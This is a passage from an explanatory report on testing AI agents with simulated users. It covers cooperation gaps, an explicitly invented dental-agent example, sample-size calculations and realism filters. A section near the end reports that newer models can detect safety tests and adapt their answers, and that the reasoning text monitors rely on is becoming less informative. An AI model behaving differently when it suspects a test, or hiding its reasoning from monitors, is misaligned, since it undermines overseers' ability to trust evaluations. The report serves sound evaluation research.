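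|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 | 40 |
| Model alone, own words | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

Before training, the simulated user rarely reproduced human mistakes, and far too many questions came out with perfect scores. Its correlation was lower than that of a test with no simulated user, in which the model answered in its own words. Training raised the correlation by 22 points for one chatbot and 26 for the other. That put it above the test with no simulated user, but for Llama only slightly, at 0.65 against 0.61.

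A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation between questions. Some of the rest is noise, because the researchers accepted questions with as few as five human answers. The unseen questions came from the same subjects, participants and chatbots as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the simulator would work for a new chatbot or a different kind of task.

Models trained to imitate people in general have done worse. In Zhou and colleagues' study, four of them played customers and scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index of similarity to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. Their small size can't be the only reason, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model about as small as most of them, scored 69.5. The models that succeeded, in ChatBench and in the telecoms company's support chats, were trained on conversations about the same kind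 of task as the test.

Using a more capable assistant as the simulator doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that better assistants were not better simulators, as did two earlier studies they cite. One plausible reason is that developers train assistants to write complete, clear and polite messages, while people's messages are often none of these. On communication style, GPT-4o scored 31.5, while people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. Designers can prompt a model to be curt, but correcting one habit can make others less realistic, as happened in the failed attempt with GPT-5 mini.

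### A report card for the dental agent

ISO/IEC lets testers vary, hold constant or randomise anything that might affect a result, or ignore it if they judge its effect negligible. Of these options, only varying the factor measures a cooperation gap. The NIST experimenters varied the screen on the boarding bridge, and a designer can do the same with the invented dental agent from the first section.

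All the figures in this example are invented. The designer writes 400 different bookings and runs each one with three simulated patients. She also recruits 200 people to play one patient each and doesn't tell them how helpful to be.

| Patient | Behaviour | Sessions | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, cooperative | Gives every fact in the first message | 400 | 84% | 80–88% |
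| Simulated, non-cooperative | Gives each fact only when the agent asks | 400 | 72% | 68–76% |
| Simulated, uncooperative | Demands another patient's slot and falsely claims that the clinic promised it | 400 | 55% | 50–60% |
| Simulated, weighted by use | 50%, 45% and 5% of the three above | | 77% | 73–81% |
| Recruited people | Their own | 200 | 66% | 59–73% |

For a success rate *p* over *n* independent sessions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The weighted score needs a wider interval than this formula gives, because the same bookings appear at every level and their results may be correlated. For that score, the table uses the widest interval consistent with the other three.

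The cooperation gap between the first two patients is 12 points. But the weighted score, calculated with the formula from the first section, is still 11 points higher than the score with people. Given the two intervals, the true difference could be about 3 to 19 points. Either the simulated patients are too easy at some level of cooperation, or the recruited people were less helpful overall than the 50–45–5 mix assumes.

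The designer could subtract 11 points from her next forecast. This is defensible for a minor update to the same agent but risky for a different agent, because the scores of ChatBench's two models dropped by very different amounts when people used them.

Critics may object that the weights are arbitrary, and the forecast depends on them. If the clinic's patients were instead 20% cooperative, 60% non-cooperative and 20% uncooperative, the forecast would be 71%. The best source for the weights is a record of what users do, though even that may come from people who were talking to a human receptionist or an older agent. A designer without good records can publish the separate scores and let each clinic apply its own weights. She can also build the test from observed behaviour, as AISI did with RealityTest, a benchmark published in June 2026 that draws on the ways real users try to find out whether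 they are talking to an AI.

### How many people a check needs

Suppose the designer wants to know whether the agent does worse with people who withhold information than with people who volunteer it. She expects success rates of 80% and 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The number of people needed in each group is therefore

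*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or 291 people per group and 582 sessions in total. A gap of five points, from 80% to 75%, would take nearly four times as many.

Comparing people with a simulated patient takes fewer human participants. The designer can run thousands of simulated sessions, which leaves almost no uncertainty about the simulated success rate, so the first term in the brackets drops out. If people succeed 70% of the time, about 165 of them are enough to detect a 10-point gap.

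These numbers assume one session per person. ISO/IEC warns that ten attempts by each of 100 people do not give the same certainty as one attempt by each of 1,000, because individuals differ in how often the system fails them. In the police trial, 401 people made 3,988 passes. If the passes had been independent, the standard error of Corsight's 89% would be about 0.5 points. The National Physical Laboratory worked from each person's own rate and reports 0.9 points, so the passes gave about as much certainty as 1,200 independent ones. If dental patients were equally consistent, the designer would need about 100 people with ten sessions each in each group to match 291 people with one session each. This might still be cheaper, because recruiting is often the expensive part.

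Adding participants also can't make up for having too few tasks. The Oxford medical study had 1,298 participants but only ten scenarios, so a larger sample would not have shown how people fare with other illnesses.

For rare and serious failures, the standard includes a shortcut called the rule of 3. If an agent resists all 300 independent attempts to deceive it, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3 in 300, or 1%. This claim covers only the kinds of deception the tester tried, and real fraudsters' attempts are not independent because they learn from one another.

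### Models that recognise a test

An over-helpful user might also distort a score by revealing the test to the model, which may then behave differently from how it would in use. Developers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and adds that inconsistent tool responses or data can reveal a test.

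Those cues come from the environment. Contrived users are plausibly a cue too, but the evidence is indirect. In the telecoms study, a classifier could reliably tell the best simulated customer's chats from real ones. But the researchers had built the classifier for that purpose, and an agent handling a refund may not notice the same differences or act on them. A designer could test this by changing the user while keeping the tasks and tools the same, and recording how often the agent mentions a test and whether its behavior changes.

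The designer would need the same records from ordinary use, because the rate at which a model correctly suspects a test means little without the rate at which it wrongly suspects one. A model that also suspects a test in nearly every real conversation would not be good at recognising tests, and its behaviour in tests might be representative of its behaviour in ordinary use.

Developers commonly monitor a model by having another model read its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. This also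 affects test designers, who rely on the same reasoning text to find out whether a model suspects a test. If the text becomes less informative, fewer mentions of testing could mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model no longer writes down its suspicions.

Some designers use a realism filter, in which a person or a model reviews each scenario and rejects or rewrites the ones that look artificial. A filter can remove giveaways such as a patient with an impossible date of birth. It works less well on faults that appear only across a whole set, because someone who reviews one patient at a time would not notice that all 400 spell their medicines correctly.

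Filters can also discard the wrong material, as GPT-5 did when it screened human conversations for Zhou and colleagues. A filter that removes terse or confused messages as defects would make a test more cooperative. The designer should report what the filter removed and rerun a sample of the tasks without the filter.

### Cost, comparability and invented rudeness

Human checks can be inexpensive. Chang and colleagues paid their 650 main participants a total of $3,250 in base pay, before bonuses and other costs. Medical or legal tests cost more because trained people must write the cases and judge the results. ISO/IEC notes that testers sometimes run a technology test, a scenario test and then an operational test, narrowing down the candidates at each stage. An AI company could similarly use simulated users to reduce twenty versions of an agent to two, then pay for human sessions with only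 those two. However, the simulation might eliminate the version people would have done best with.

A stronger objection is that scores can't be compared if every company invents its own difficult customers. Face recognition testers avoid this by running each new product on the same recordings. Recorded conversations can't be reused this way, because the customer's second message was a reply to the original agent, and a new agent may have asked something else. Replayed cars have the same problem, since they can't brake in response to a new vehicle. Designers can instead freeze the simulated user's model and instructions and keep the cooperative version of the test as a baseline. Older results then remain comparable, and the added levels of cooperation provide information the old score lacked. The model is harder to freeze if it is a commercial one that its developer later withdraws.

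Finally, a simulated user instructed to be rude may be no more realistic than one who is always polite. An agent could score poorly with such a user because the simulation is unrealistic, and training an agent on unhelpful simulated users may teach it to handle only the simulated behaviour. The rude version is still useful as a stress test, for instance to check whether an agent runs out of steps while apologising. To predict from this score how an agent will perform with real users, the designer would need evidence that they are rude in the same way and about as often.
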